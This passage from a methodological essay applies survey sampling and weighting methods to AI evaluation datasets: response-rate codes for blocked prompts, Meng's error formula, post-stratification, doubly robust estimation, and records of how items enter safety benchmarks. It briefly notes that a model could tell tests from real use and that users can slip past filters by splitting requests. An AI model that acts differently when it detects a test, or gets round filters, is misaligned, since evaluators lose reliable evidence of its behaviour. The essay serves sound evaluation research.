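| Break-off | An agent run stops early, or an annotator leaves partway through |
| Non-contact | A filter or server error keeps the prompt from the model |
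| Unknown eligibility | A user deletes a sampled conversation before anyone checks its language |
| Not eligible | A duplicate, or a prompt outside the target population |

When a phone carrier blocks a survey's text message, the pollster can classify the recipient as having unknown eligibility, because the pollster may not know whether that person qualifies. But an evaluator usually knows that a blocked prompt belongs in the test, so the prompt should stay in the denominator.

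AAPOR defines six response rates and doesn't accept a report that gives only "the response rate is X". Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 conversations from a log. It scores 1,200, gets no result for 300 eligible ones, can't establish the eligibility of 250 and finds that 250 are ineligible. Response Rate 1 counts all the unknown cases as eligible, which gives 1,200 out of 1,750, or 68.6%. Response Rate 5 counts none of them as eligible, which gives 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%. Response Rate 3 uses an estimate of how many are eligible. Of the 1,750 conversations with known eligibility, 1,500 were eligible, and applying that share to the unknown cases gives 70%. Rates 2, 4 and 6 are the same calculations with partial interviews counted as responses. If the inclusion probabilities differ, the evaluator should use design weights instead of simple counts.

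Model evaluators need to define refusal precisely. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused 29.8% of conversations in which a user asked directly for its opinion. The rate is only 7.9% if a topic counts as refused only when the model refused all three types of user who raised it.

Evaluators also need a rule for retries. In a survey, someone who refuses and then doesn't answer the next call still counts as a refusal, unless a later call produces an interview or shows that the person was ineligible. An evaluator who retries a prompt until the model answers will record its most compliant response, so evaluators should also record the number of attempts. Pollsters must report any substitutes, because a substitute's inclusion probability is unknown. Replacing a blocked prompt with a milder one that gets through is the same kind of substitution.

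Some evaluators already keep similar records. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) records one of four outcomes for each of 970 prompts: answered, refused by the model, blocked before reaching the model, or blocked after the model had responded. These outcomes let readers separate the model's behavior from the filter's.

The bias in a score depends on both the share of cases missing and how those cases differ from the rest, so a score can be wrong despite a high response rate or accurate despite a low one. Readers can work out the share missing from the codes, which is enough to calculate bounds on the score.

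### When a blocked prompt should count as safe

Developers can reply that a filter is part of the product, so a blocked prompt should count as a success because the user didn't receive the dangerous recipe they asked for. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) takes this position in a test of 480 prompts seeking hazardous biological information, scoring blocked prompts as refusals but counting them separately.

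Counting blocked prompts as safe is right for a claim about the product as tested, but not for a claim about the model. With 93 blocked prompts counted as safe, GPT-5.6 Sol gave detailed hazardous information in response to 21.5% of the prompts. Among the prompts that reached the model, the rate was about 27%. Without the filter, the rate over all 480 prompts could be anywhere from 21.5% to about 41%, depending on how the model answered the 93 that were blocked. The top of that range is above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 36.7%. A company that plans to use the model without the same filter needs the full range.

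Counting blocked prompts as safe outcomes rewards a filter that blocks too much, so the evaluator should also report how often the filter blocks harmless prompts. A block is weaker evidence of safety if the same prompt sometimes gets through on another try, or if a user can avoid the filter by splitting a request into parts.

Blocked prompts can also leave too little evidence about the model. In *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean safety dataset, Google's filters blocked about 40% of 1,160 prompts in an image test and left only three scored cases for one type of prompt. *AssurAI* interprets this as a sign of strong enforcement. The blocking is reasonable evidence about the filters, but three cases provide very little evidence about how the model handles prompts that get past them.

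The argument doesn't apply to values questions, because an error message doesn't express a moderate opinion. It also fails when the blocked model is the judge. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to identify harmful videos, and Gemini's safety filter rejected about 1.1% of the material. Where the researchers could trace a block to a search term, the rejection rate was about 4.8% for nudity and close to zero for gambling. Counting the rejected videos as safe would have hidden some of the content the audit was meant to find.

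## Adjusting a score when selection probabilities are unknown

Evaluators usually don't know how likely each prompt was to enter a curated dataset, even if they recorded what happened to every prompt. A specialist who writes 500 jailbreaks could have written many others, and nobody can say what chance each one had. Without inclusion probabilities, an evaluator can't compute design weights. To estimate a failure rate in ordinary use, the evaluator has to estimate the weights or predict the outcomes of items that nobody selected. Both approaches require an assumption about how selection worked, which the scored items can't confirm.

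### How a tiny correlation distorts a score

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error of a sample average that holds however someone chose the sample:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly selection goes together with the outcome, counting each member of the population as 1 if selected and 0 if not. (It is a different *ρ* from the one in the design effect.)

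Meng's formula is exact. The gap between the sample average and the population average equals the covariance of selection and outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance is *ρ* times the product of their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of selection is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so dividing by *f* gives the formula.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of a million logged conversations. A team picks 500 that look interesting and finds failures in 8% of them. The square root is about 44.7 and *σ* is about 0.1, so a *ρ* of only 0.016 accounts for the whole error of 7 percentage points. A correlation that most researchers would dismiss as too small to matter makes the failure rate look eight times its true value.

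Random sampling keeps *ρ* near zero. In a simple random sample, the typical size of *ρ* is one divided by the square root of the population size, or 0.001 for a population of a million conversations.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem by sampling PRISM's rejected responses at about twice the rate of chosen ones. They treated PRISM's 68,371 rated responses as the whole population, so they knew the true averages. Participants had given the responses they chose an average rating of 81.7 out of 100, and the others 54.1. A sample with too few chosen responses therefore makes people look less satisfied than they were.

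With 5% of the responses sampled, the magnitude of *ρ* was 0.029. Kawano and colleagues treated the sample as random, estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type, and repeated this 100 times. The bias did not shrink as they added labels, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time. The bias was about as large as that of a typical online panel of volunteers, so the experiment isn't an extreme case.

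For estimating the overall average, a biased 5% sample of PRISM, with about 3,400 labels, is roughly as accurate as a simple random sample of 63 labels. This calculation is not in their paper. Meng's formula puts the biased sample's error at 0.029 × √19 × *σ*, or 0.126*σ*. The typical error of a simple random sample of *n* labels is *σ*/√*n*, which equals 0.126*σ* when *n* is 63.

A larger sample raises *f* and so shrinks the square root in Meng's formula, but it reduces the error only if *ρ* stays the same. If the evaluator doubles the sample to 10% and still takes rejected responses at twice the rate, *ρ* rises to about 0.042 and the error is still 0.126*σ*. The estimate from about 6,800 labels is then still only as accurate as one from 63 random labels. The intervals around the wrong value are narrower, so they miss the true value more often.

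An automatic judge doesn't solve the problem of unknown selection probabilities. Prediction-powered inference uses labeled responses to correct the judge's scores, but the correction is biased if the labeled responses are a biased sample. In PRISM, an AI judge scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while participants rated them about 28 points higher. The judge's scores therefore contained little information about the difference in ratings that had distorted the sample.

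### Post-stratification

*Post-stratification* is the simplest adjustment. The evaluator divides the population into groups of known size, calculates the average outcome among the sampled items in each group, and adds up those averages, weighted by each group's share of the population.

In PRISM, the groups could be chosen and rejected responses. Kawano and colleagues' settings imply that participants chose roughly 40% of all responses, while chosen responses made up only about 26% of the biased sample. The two averages are

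biased sample: 0.26 × 81.7 + 0.74 × 54.1 = about 61

post-stratified: 0.40 × 81.7 + 0.60 × 54.1 = about 65.

The second figure is right because Kawano and colleagues made selection depend only on whether the participant had chosen the response. Post-stratification assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome within each group. An evaluator who didn't know how the sample arose might have grouped the responses by topic instead. Grouping by topic would have removed almost none of the bias if participants chose about the same share of responses on every topic.

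Post-stratification reweights a dataset's topics to match their shares in actual use, but it assumes that the prompts within each topic are typical of that topic. Curated safety datasets often violate this assumption. Suppose 70% of a dataset's prompts are about medicine and 30% about law, while in actual use the shares are 20% and 80%. If the model fails on 10% of the medical prompts and 2% of the legal ones, its unweighted failure rate is 7.6%, and post-stratification lowers the estimate to 3.6%. But if the writers kept only tricky questions, and the model fails half as often on typical ones in both topics, the true rate is 1.8%.

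The dataset would contain the same prompts and the same failures whether the true rate was 3.6% or 1.8%. To determine which is right, the evaluator would need results for prompts that the writers left out. Kawano and colleagues cite a general proof by Geert Molenberghs and others that for any model in which selection depends on unseen outcomes, there is another that fits the observed data equally well and in which selection doesn't depend on them.

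Sometimes an evaluator knows the share of each language and the share of each topic in use, but not the share of each combination. In that case, *raking* adjusts the weights to match the language shares, then the topic shares, and repeats until both match. It needs less information than post-stratification but assumes that the unknown combinations don't matter much.

### Inverse-probability weighting

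Grouping becomes impractical when many characteristics matter. Twelve hazards, ten languages and five prompt lengths make 600 groups, and a dataset of 500 prompts can't fill them. *Inverse-probability weighting* avoids this by estimating how likely each item was to be selected, given all its characteristics, and weighting it by one divided by that estimate. The formula is the same as for design weights, but the probabilities come from a statistical model instead of a random draw.

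The evaluator first needs a reference sample that represents the target, such as 1,000 conversations drawn at random from a log. The evaluator then mixes these with 1,000 prompts from the dataset and trains a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from the dataset, prompts like it are four times as common there as in the log, so its weight is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A prompt with a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.90/0.10, or 9.

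If some scores are missing, the evaluator also divides each available score's weight by the probability that the response was scored. Guerdan and colleagues combine both corrections in a single weight. If raters judge only half of the responses of a certain kind, each of those judgments counts double. The evaluator then takes the weighted average of the scores.

Sarig and colleagues point out that the weights don't depend on the outcome, so an evaluator can use one set for several measures, such as how harmful and how helpful the answers are.

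Weighting by a classifier's probabilities assumes that the evaluator has recorded everything that affects both selection and outcome, in both the dataset and the reference sample. Sarig and colleagues' software ignores any characteristic missing from either one. If the dataset records how hard its writers thought each prompt was but the reference sample doesn't, the weights can't account for difficulty. The classifier's probabilities must also be accurate, especially when they are small. A prompt with a 1% chance of coming from the dataset gets a weight of 99, so a single failure on it can dominate the estimate. Guerdan and colleagues warn that this instability is a serious problem with text, which varies in so many ways.

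The evaluator can at least check whether the dataset and the target overlap. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, few dataset prompts resemble real ones, and weighting can do little to correct the score. This is a real risk for prompts written as tests, since GPT-5.2 could easily tell OpenAI's traditional evaluations from real conversations. But good overlap wouldn't show that the weights are right, because selection could still depend on something nobody recorded.

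### Doubly robust estimation

An evaluator can also train a model on the scored items to predict outcomes for the target, then average the predictions. *Doubly robust estimation* combines predictions with weights:

estimate = average prediction for the target + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the dataset.

The second term measures how far off the predictions are on items with known outcomes, after those items are weighted to resemble the target. Apart from chance error, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

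Suppose 90% of the conversations in a dataset are single-message and 10% are long, while in the target the shares are 60% and 40%. The model fails in 2% of the single-message conversations and 12% of the long ones. The true failure rate in the target is 6%, but the plain average of the dataset is 3%. The correct weights are two thirds for a single-message conversation and 4 for a long one.

| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
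|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (5% for everything) | Right | 5% | +1 point | 6% |
| Right (2% and 12%) | Wrong (all equal) | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| Wrong (5% for everything) | Wrong (all equal) | 5% | −2 points | 3% |

When both are wrong in this example, the method gives the same answer as doing nothing.

Guerdan and colleagues developed a version for human ratings of AI responses. They tell an AI judge to rate each response as a person with particular characteristics would, such as an older woman with a college degree. They use these "persona ratings" as inputs to the prediction model rather than as real opinions, along with facts about the rater and the response. This helps if the persona ratings resemble human ones. They also split the data into parts and correct each part using models trained on the others, so the models can't look accurate merely by memorizing their training data.

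The method still assumes that people and responses with the same recorded characteristics would produce the same average rating in the dataset as in the target. If 65-year-old crowdworkers are less easily offended than other 65-year-olds with the same recorded background, neither the predictions nor the weights will correct for this difference, because the models behind both rely on the same incomplete records.

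Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on fully simulated data and on partly simulated versions of PRISM and DICES, varying the sampling bias and the quality of the persona ratings. The method's intervals remained reliable at higher levels of bias than those of the leading existing methods, which don't correct for selection. Averaging only the human ratings or only the persona ratings gave unreliable intervals. The results are encouraging, but the researchers created the bias themselves, so the tests can't show whether the records of a real curated dataset contain enough information to correct its bias.

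Kawano and colleagues designed their main experiments to isolate how much the predictions contribute. They used the same combination of predictions and weighted corrections but drew the samples at random with known probabilities, so the weights were right by design. With 6,837 PRISM ratings, the results for average satisfaction were as follows.

| Information used | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
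|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 2.51 | 95.0% |
| Ratings and an AI judge | 2.42 | 95.0% |
| Ratings, judge and details of the conversation | 2.15 | 94.9% |

The predictions reduced the typical error by about 14% at best. The intervals were already reliable without them because the samples were random. Poor predictions can increase the error. When Kawano and colleagues used a weak older model's answers as predictions to estimate a model's accuracy on 34 types of task, the typical error rose from 8.2 to 10.6 percentage points. A version that reduced the influence of poor predictions lowered it to 8.0. An evaluator working with a curated dataset also has to estimate the weights, which is harder, and these figures don't cover that step.

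### Weighting AIR-Bench by topics in WildChat

Yu and colleagues applied a form of post-stratification to real benchmark scores. They estimated how often users would encounter harmful content by multiplying, for each topic, the share of AIR-Bench prompts that a model did not refuse by the topic's share of WildChat.

The main-text table in the August 2026 version of the paper contains an error. For Claude 3 Haiku, it gives 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the refusal rates and WildChat shares beside those results give about 0.0015 and 0.0090. The appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and its results for both topics follow from its inputs for all 20 models. The main table therefore seems to have swapped the two topics' refusal rates and results but not their WildChat shares. Recalculating every row gives these figures.

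| Topic | Share of WildChat | Refused (main text) | Result | Refused (appendix) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.978 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.951 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0015 | 0.848 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0090 | 0.806 | 0.0115 |

The correction changes two earlier figures for Claude 3 Haiku that were based on the main text's rates. When the four categories are weighted by their WildChat shares, the model fails to refuse 18.5% of requests in them, not 15.4%. These failures make up about 1.3% of all queries, not 1.1%.

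Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one topic because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. Totals across topics can rank models differently. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85.1% of requests across the four topics, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refuses 82.9%. But the weighted failures add up to 2.0% of queries for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests, which dominate the WildChat shares.

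### Topics are not harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues calculated the WildChat shares by running OpenAI's moderation tool on the conversations and finding the percentage it flagged in each category. These shares don't measure how often people make harmful requests, because the tool detects kinds of content and could flag a love scene for a novel or a historian's question about a massacre.

Zeng and colleagues designed each AIR-Bench prompt so that a human reader could clearly see its risky intention. They also meant the versions in dialect or with appeals to authority to be more effective against models trained to be safe. A model's failure rate on these prompts therefore can't be taken as its failure rate on everything that a moderation tool flags. Yu and colleagues' calculation also counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, including the vague answers that Zeng and colleagues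 score as 0.5 instead of 0.

A better calculation would multiply the share of messages that the tool flags, the share of those that are truly harmful requests, and the failure rate on such requests. Yu and colleagues' method in effect assumes that every flagged message is a harmful request. If only 10% of the messages flagged for sexual content were, Claude 3 Haiku's result would fall from 1.15% of queries to about 0.12%, even if AIR-Bench gave the right failure rate. The total would also have to include harmful requests that the tool misses. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and another tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When they checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic.

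The source of the conversations matters even more, given the kinds of users WildChat may have attracted. Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation tool on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and it flagged only 0.08% for sexual content and 0.06% for violence. With those rates, Claude 3 Haiku's result for sexual content would be about 0.016% of queries instead of 1.15%, and less than twice the result for violence instead of nearly ten times. ShareGPT isn't a random sample of use either, since people choose what to share.

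Yu and colleagues warn about WildChat's sampling bias and say that they aren't trying to estimate risk precisely. They are right that the frequency of requests matters as well as the failure rate. But the tenfold gap between sexual content and violence depends on using WildChat, so it shouldn't be treated as a fact about chatbots in general.

Researchers estimating a chatbot company's yearly costs from copyright claims needed the share of queries that were jailbreaks asking for copyrighted material, but they could find only the share that were jailbreaks of any kind, about 1% of WildChat. They used that figure and noted that it probably made the estimate too high. The result was on the order of $10,000 a year. If only one jailbreak in a hundred concerned copyright, it would be about $100.

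Weighting by use can also turn a score into a measure of popularity. In a test of responses to American teenagers who disclosed suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below their standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. After weighting by estimated use and severity, they put GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm at about 14 times Claude's, largely because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of use and Claude had 3%. The weighted estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but it doesn't mean that a teenager would be safer using Claude instead.

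### When to stop weighting

Weighting can't correct for a group with no sampled items. About 47% of the messages in WildChat are not in English. A test with only English prompts has no non-English result to multiply by 0.47, just as Sarig and colleagues' survey of the United States has no Canadian answers to weight more heavily.

Software may produce a score even when the dataset has no results for some languages. If an evaluator merges all languages into one group, the weighted score depends on the unstated assumption that the evaluated model behaves the same in each. A prediction model will give a failure rate for Hindi even if it was fitted without any Hindi results, and doubly robust estimation can't correct that prediction because the dataset contains no Hindi outcomes to compare it with.

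A group with only a few items is nearly as bad. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 prompts has only three from a group that makes up 20% of use. Each of the three needs a weight of about 67, and the others get about 0.8. The effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 72, and one failure among the three adds almost 7 percentage points to the score.

At that point the evaluator can narrow the claim to the groups the dataset covers, or report bounds like those for missing outcomes. With 47% of use missing, the bounds would be 47 points apart, so collecting new data is usually better. The PRISM calculation suggests that this needn't be expensive, since 200 randomly drawn responses would have given about three times as much information about average satisfaction as the 3,400 biased ones. Kawano and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of data, so that a random sample guards against the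 selection bias in a larger collection, such as conversations flagged for review.

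## Recording how each item entered the dataset

An evaluator who combines a random sample with a larger set of flagged conversations needs to know which source each conversation came from. Dataset builders know this while they work, along with the size of the original pool, the rules used to remove items, and the number of missing results. Later users can rarely work any of this out from the prompts alone.

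Other fields have the same problem. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of datasets for classifying encrypted internet traffic, builders mainly publish network samples and final labels. Other researchers can train models on the data and reproduce the published scores, but they may be unable to tell which connections the builders discarded during labeling. Anyone who reuses the data in a new dataset can pass the problem on.

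### What documentation standards ask about selection

The best-known template for describing a dataset is the list of questions in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which is modeled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. One question is "If the dataset is a sample, then what is the larger set?" Another is about the sampling strategy, with "probabilistic with specific sampling probabilities" as one example. Creators should also say when they collected the data, whether they removed any of it and whether they saved the raw version.

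A builder who answers these questions fully would give later users much of what they need. But the template has no separate place for the number of items each filter removed, and creators can answer the sampling question without saying much. For example, the datasheet in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024) covers StatQA, a benchmark of statistics questions. Under sampling strategy, the researchers wrote that StatQA "is newly curated" and then explained how they drew a smaller version from it. Readers learn how well the smaller version represents StatQA, but they still don't know what larger population StatQA represents. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard regard every dataset as a sample of some larger set, so they would not accept "newly curated". They recommend naming the original population, the purpose of the sampling and the method.

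Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for language datasets in 2018, concentrate more on people. They cover why the creators chose the texts, who wrote them and who annotated them. AAPOR sets stricter rules for pollsters, expecting members who publish a poll to define the population, describe the sampling frame and explain how they selected or recruited the sample.

Newer guidance for AI evaluations covers selection unevenly. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues tell benchmark builders to use good sampling strategies but include no item for recording them. They ask more of builders who adapt an earlier dataset, who should name it, explain what they changed and compare results on the old and new versions. Yu and colleagues want the builders of safety benchmarks to list the risks they left out and their assumptions about how people will use the model.

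NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposes a template for publicly documenting AI datasets, with fields for the method of selecting items, the share of synthetic content, and changes between versions. The field for cleaning and filtering calls for a description of the decisions but doesn't mention counts. In July 2026, NIST released a fuller draft for comment, which it plans to revise and then submit to private-sector standards bodies.

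Other guides are for evaluators who choose an existing benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a January 2026 NIST draft, AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft and advises evaluators to write down what each benchmark claims to measure, judge the claim from what they can learn about how the benchmark was made, and read some of the items. Evaluators can follow this advice only if the builders have published that information, but the guide does not cover how to build benchmarks. It also excludes tests of refusals and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which rules out much of alignment evaluation.

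Several groups have also designed short standard summaries. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes one to make evaluation reports easier to find and reproduce, and to improve accountability. The separate *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. Its benchmark section has a field for where the data came from and how it was collected and processed, and its test run section can list the identifiers of the items used. Neither section has a field for filter counts or inclusion probabilities. Reuel and colleagues also compared 15 earlier formats and tools. They classify STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and BetterBench, a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, as covering evaluation reporting only partly or indirectly.

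Literature reviews offer a better model for reporting filter counts. Reviewers who follow PRISMA, a widely used checklist for systematic reviews, report how many records they found, how many they included, and why they excluded studies that seemed to qualify. Reuel and colleagues completed the checklist for their own review, in which they narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52.

Bean and colleagues also gave such counts for their review of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini removed 1,667 of the papers found by the keyword search, and the human reviewers removed only 77, so the model's mistakes could matter much more. Bean and colleagues checked the model against human labels for 50 papers and reported an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of eligible papers it found with the share of its selections that were eligible. Fifty papers are too few to estimate reliably how many of the 1,667 were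 eligible.

For a survey of benchmark papers, Wang drew random samples from the included papers and from three pools of discarded ones. Wang judged the sampled papers' eligibility without seeing the language model's decisions, and recorded the group sizes and selection probabilities. Readers can use these records to estimate how many eligible papers the survey missed. Benchmark builders could do the same with the prompts they discard.

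### How often builders provide this information

Dataset builders usually say where their data came from but are much vaguer about what it should represent. For *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) had two people score the public documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. A topic got one point if the documentation mentioned it and two if readers could inspect it in the data, the metadata or the scoring rules. All 16 resources got two points for their sources but only one for the users or settings that the results were meant for. Nine got one point for saying who the annotators were.

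The zero for intended users may partly reflect a strict standard, since builders can't easily attach a target population to each item. But the gap has practical consequences. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that a medical benchmark's documentation can show that its questions came from professional exams without showing how far the scores apply to clinicians in different healthcare settings. The sample is also small, consists mostly of general tests, and does not include PRISM and DICES, which publish information about each rater.

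Reuel and colleagues examined many more benchmarks, 635 in total, but in less detail. The median benchmark had information for about three of the 28 fields in their format (10.7%). Builders aren't responsible for all of this gap. Reuel and colleagues take much of their information from cards that software compiles from papers and data repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a card. A well-documented benchmark without one would still get a low score. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

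Neither audit counted how often dataset builders report the number of items each filter removed or each item's probability of inclusion. The closest figure for safety tests is from Yu and colleagues, who found that only 34% of safety benchmarks state which risks they leave out, but this covers only one kind of exclusion.

Requiring documentation may not be enough. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studied how forensic laboratories test software that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. A professional standard requires the laboratories to keep their results so that third parties can examine them. Many of their reports still describe the test samples vaguely, or give the range of one characteristic, such as the total amount of DNA, but not another, such as the mixture proportions. A standard for AI datasets would have the same weakness if builders could meet it by writing that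 they had "filtered prompts for quality".

### A record of the inclusion route

The following record combines the questions in the documents described above with the counts and statuses that pollsters use. It has one part for the dataset and one for each item. None of those documents contains the whole record.

Suppose a company builds a test of whether its chatbot refuses forbidden requests. It starts with 6,000 candidate prompts. It first removes near-duplicates, then prompts that fail a legal review, and finally prompts that three reference models all refused.

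| | Written by contractors | Reused | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Duplicates removed | 200 | 500 | 200 | 900 |
| Removed in legal review | 150 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Removed because all three models refused | 1,000 | 750 | 1,050 | 2,800 |
| Sent to the tested model | 1,050 | 300 | 650 | 2,000 |
| Blocked | 100 | 10 | 40 | 150 |
| Scored | 950 | 290 | 610 | 1,850 |

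A third of the candidates reached the tested model, and filtering also changed the mixture of sources. Contractors wrote 40% of the candidates but 52.5% of the prompts sent to the model, while the share of reused prompts fell from about 27% to 15%. Without the breakdown by source, a user might assume that the final dataset had the same mixture as the original pool.

The company also draws 280 of the 2,800 refused prompts at random as a check sample, which it sends separately and leaves out of the main score. Each sampled prompt has a design weight of 10, so a user can estimate how a new model would do on all 2,800 and use that to correct for the third filter.

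The rest of the dataset-level record could look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invented dataset | Later question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Forbidden requests that users type in any language, June to December 2026 | What is the score an estimate of? |
| Sources and dates | 30 contractors, February 2026; a random 1,600 of the 8,000 prompts in two datasets from 2023 and 2024; one named model, March 2026 | Could the pool include a recent kind of misuse? |
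| Known exclusions | Requests not in English, about 35% of the target; attacks spread over several messages, share unknown | How large could the coverage bias be? |
| Selection rule | Every prompt that passes all three filters, plus the check sample | Can users calculate design weights? |
| Filters | The counts above; the similarity threshold; the reasons for legal removals; the three models' names, versions and settings | Which models might the filter have put at a disadvantage? |
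| Missing outcomes | 150 prompts blocked before reaching the model, on each of three attempts | How wide are the bounds on the score? |
| Version changes | Version 1.1, June 2026: corrected the scoring of 12 cut-off answers; same prompts | Are an old and a new score comparable? |

Some entries need more detail than their names suggest. For duplicates, the builder should record which copy they keep. If the rule always keeps a contractor's prompt over an identical reused one, the reused column will lose more prompts, as it does in the example. For the filter with reference models, the builder should record how many times each model answered. Because answers vary between runs, the filter would remove fewer prompts with three answers per model than with one if it requires every answer to be a refusal.

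Missing outcomes are specific to a test run, because another company's model may be behind a different filter. The evaluator should therefore start a new entry for each model, using the final status codes described earlier, and record how the prompts reached the model. MLCommons makes agreements with providers to authorize its test prompts, which could otherwise trigger abuse detection systems. These agreements reduce the number of missing results, but ordinary users don't have them, so the scores may not reflect all of the product's protections.

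The list of version changes should include mistakes the builder has corrected. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a case study of two models on five benchmarks, found errors in its own scoring software for TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, after they had already produced numbers that looked good enough to publish. It recommends a public log that records the date each error was found, how it was found, which results it affected and what readers would have seen otherwise. Without such a log, nobody can distinguish a builder who found and repaired errors from one who never looked for them.

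### One line for each prompt

The item-level record should cover all 6,000 candidates, including those that the filters removed. Three of the lines could contain the following.

| Field | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Contractor 7 | Older dataset 2 | Generating model |
| Family | No near-copies | Six near-copies in the older datasets | No near-copies |
| Chance of entering the pool | Unknown | About 0.74 for the family, from the older datasets; unknown before that | Unknown |
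| Chance of selection from the pool | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Filters passed | All three | All three | First two |
| Final status | Scored | Blocked | Check sample |

The inclusion probability needs two entries because the company knows how it treated the prompts in its pool but not how likely most of them were to get there. The probability for the whole route is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it is unknown if any step's probability is unknown. The company can calculate design weights to generalize from the dataset to the 4,800 prompts left after legal review, but not from those prompts to the requests that people will actually type.

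Prompt B belongs to a family of six near-copies in the older datasets. The company drew a fifth of the prompts in those datasets, so each copy had a 20% chance of selection, but the chance that at least one would enter the pool was about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). A user who assumed 20% would give the surviving copy almost four times the correct weight. To avoid this, the company has to count copies in the older datasets as well as in its own pool.

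When specialists write a dataset's items, nearly every inclusion probability will be unknown. Entering "unknown" is still better than leaving the field blank, because analysts often treat items without weights as equally likely to have been selected. The entry makes it clear that an unweighted average describes only the prompts in the dataset.

Source codes and families are useful even without probabilities. A user can check whether a model fails mainly on generated prompts, calculate a margin of error that accounts for families, or see whether a conclusion depends on one contractor's work. If an older dataset turns out to have leaked into a model's training data, the user can remove the prompts that came from that dataset.

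### Secrecy, privacy and dangerous content

Dataset builders have good reasons not to publish everything they record about how each item entered the dataset. They can publish some fields as counts and show others only to an auditor whom both they and their readers trust, but each arrangement has a drawback.

| Concern | What the builder can publish | What an auditor can see | What is lost either way |
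|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of hidden prompts | Sources, rules and counts for each filter | Prompts and item-level records | The public can't search the prompts for gaps |
| Privacy of logged users | Counts and inclusion probabilities for large groups | Item records without names, on the company's computers | Conversations that users delete |
| Dangerous content | Number removed, by broad reason | Removed prompts that the builder may legally keep | Prompts that the builder has to destroy |
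| Gaming | Target population and known exclusions | Check sample and exact filter thresholds | Developers can still concentrate on what the test covers |

Keeping test prompts secret is often justified. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test. NIST now runs a program that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a developer who reads that three models refused 2,800 prompts can't tell how those prompts were worded. MLCommons argues that AILuminate's methods should be open even though its prompts have to stay private.

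Readers then have to trust the counts. The company can make them easier to check by publishing a cryptographic hash of each prompt, as the template in NIST's outline allows. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing one letter changes the code, and nobody can practically calculate the text from the code. If the company publishes 6,000 hashes before it starts filtering, an auditor can later confirm that it has handed over the same 6,000 prompts. Someone who guesses the exact wording of a prompt could confirm the guess, so the company should add a secret random string to each prompt before calculating its hash. An auditor still can't detect prompts that the company discarded before publishing the hashes.

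An auditor can also make mistakes or be too lenient with the company. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, readers may reasonably give the audit less weight than one by a regulator or by a researcher who chose which records to inspect. Even when an audit is good, most readers see its conclusion but not the evidence. A doctor who could read a private medical test might notice within minutes that it contains nothing about drug interactions, but an auditor may not think to check.

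For logged conversations, even counts can reveal private information. A table that lists one blocked conversation in Icelandic about HIV treatment might identify the user to someone who knows them. The company can combine languages or leave out groups with fewer than ten conversations, but it must also ensure that readers can't recover a missing number by subtracting the others from the total. These steps remove detail about the smallest groups, whose results are already the hardest to estimate. An auditor can still see that detail, but only if the company's agreement with its users permits it. When a user deletes a sampled conversation, the company should delete its content and record only that one sampled conversation is missing.

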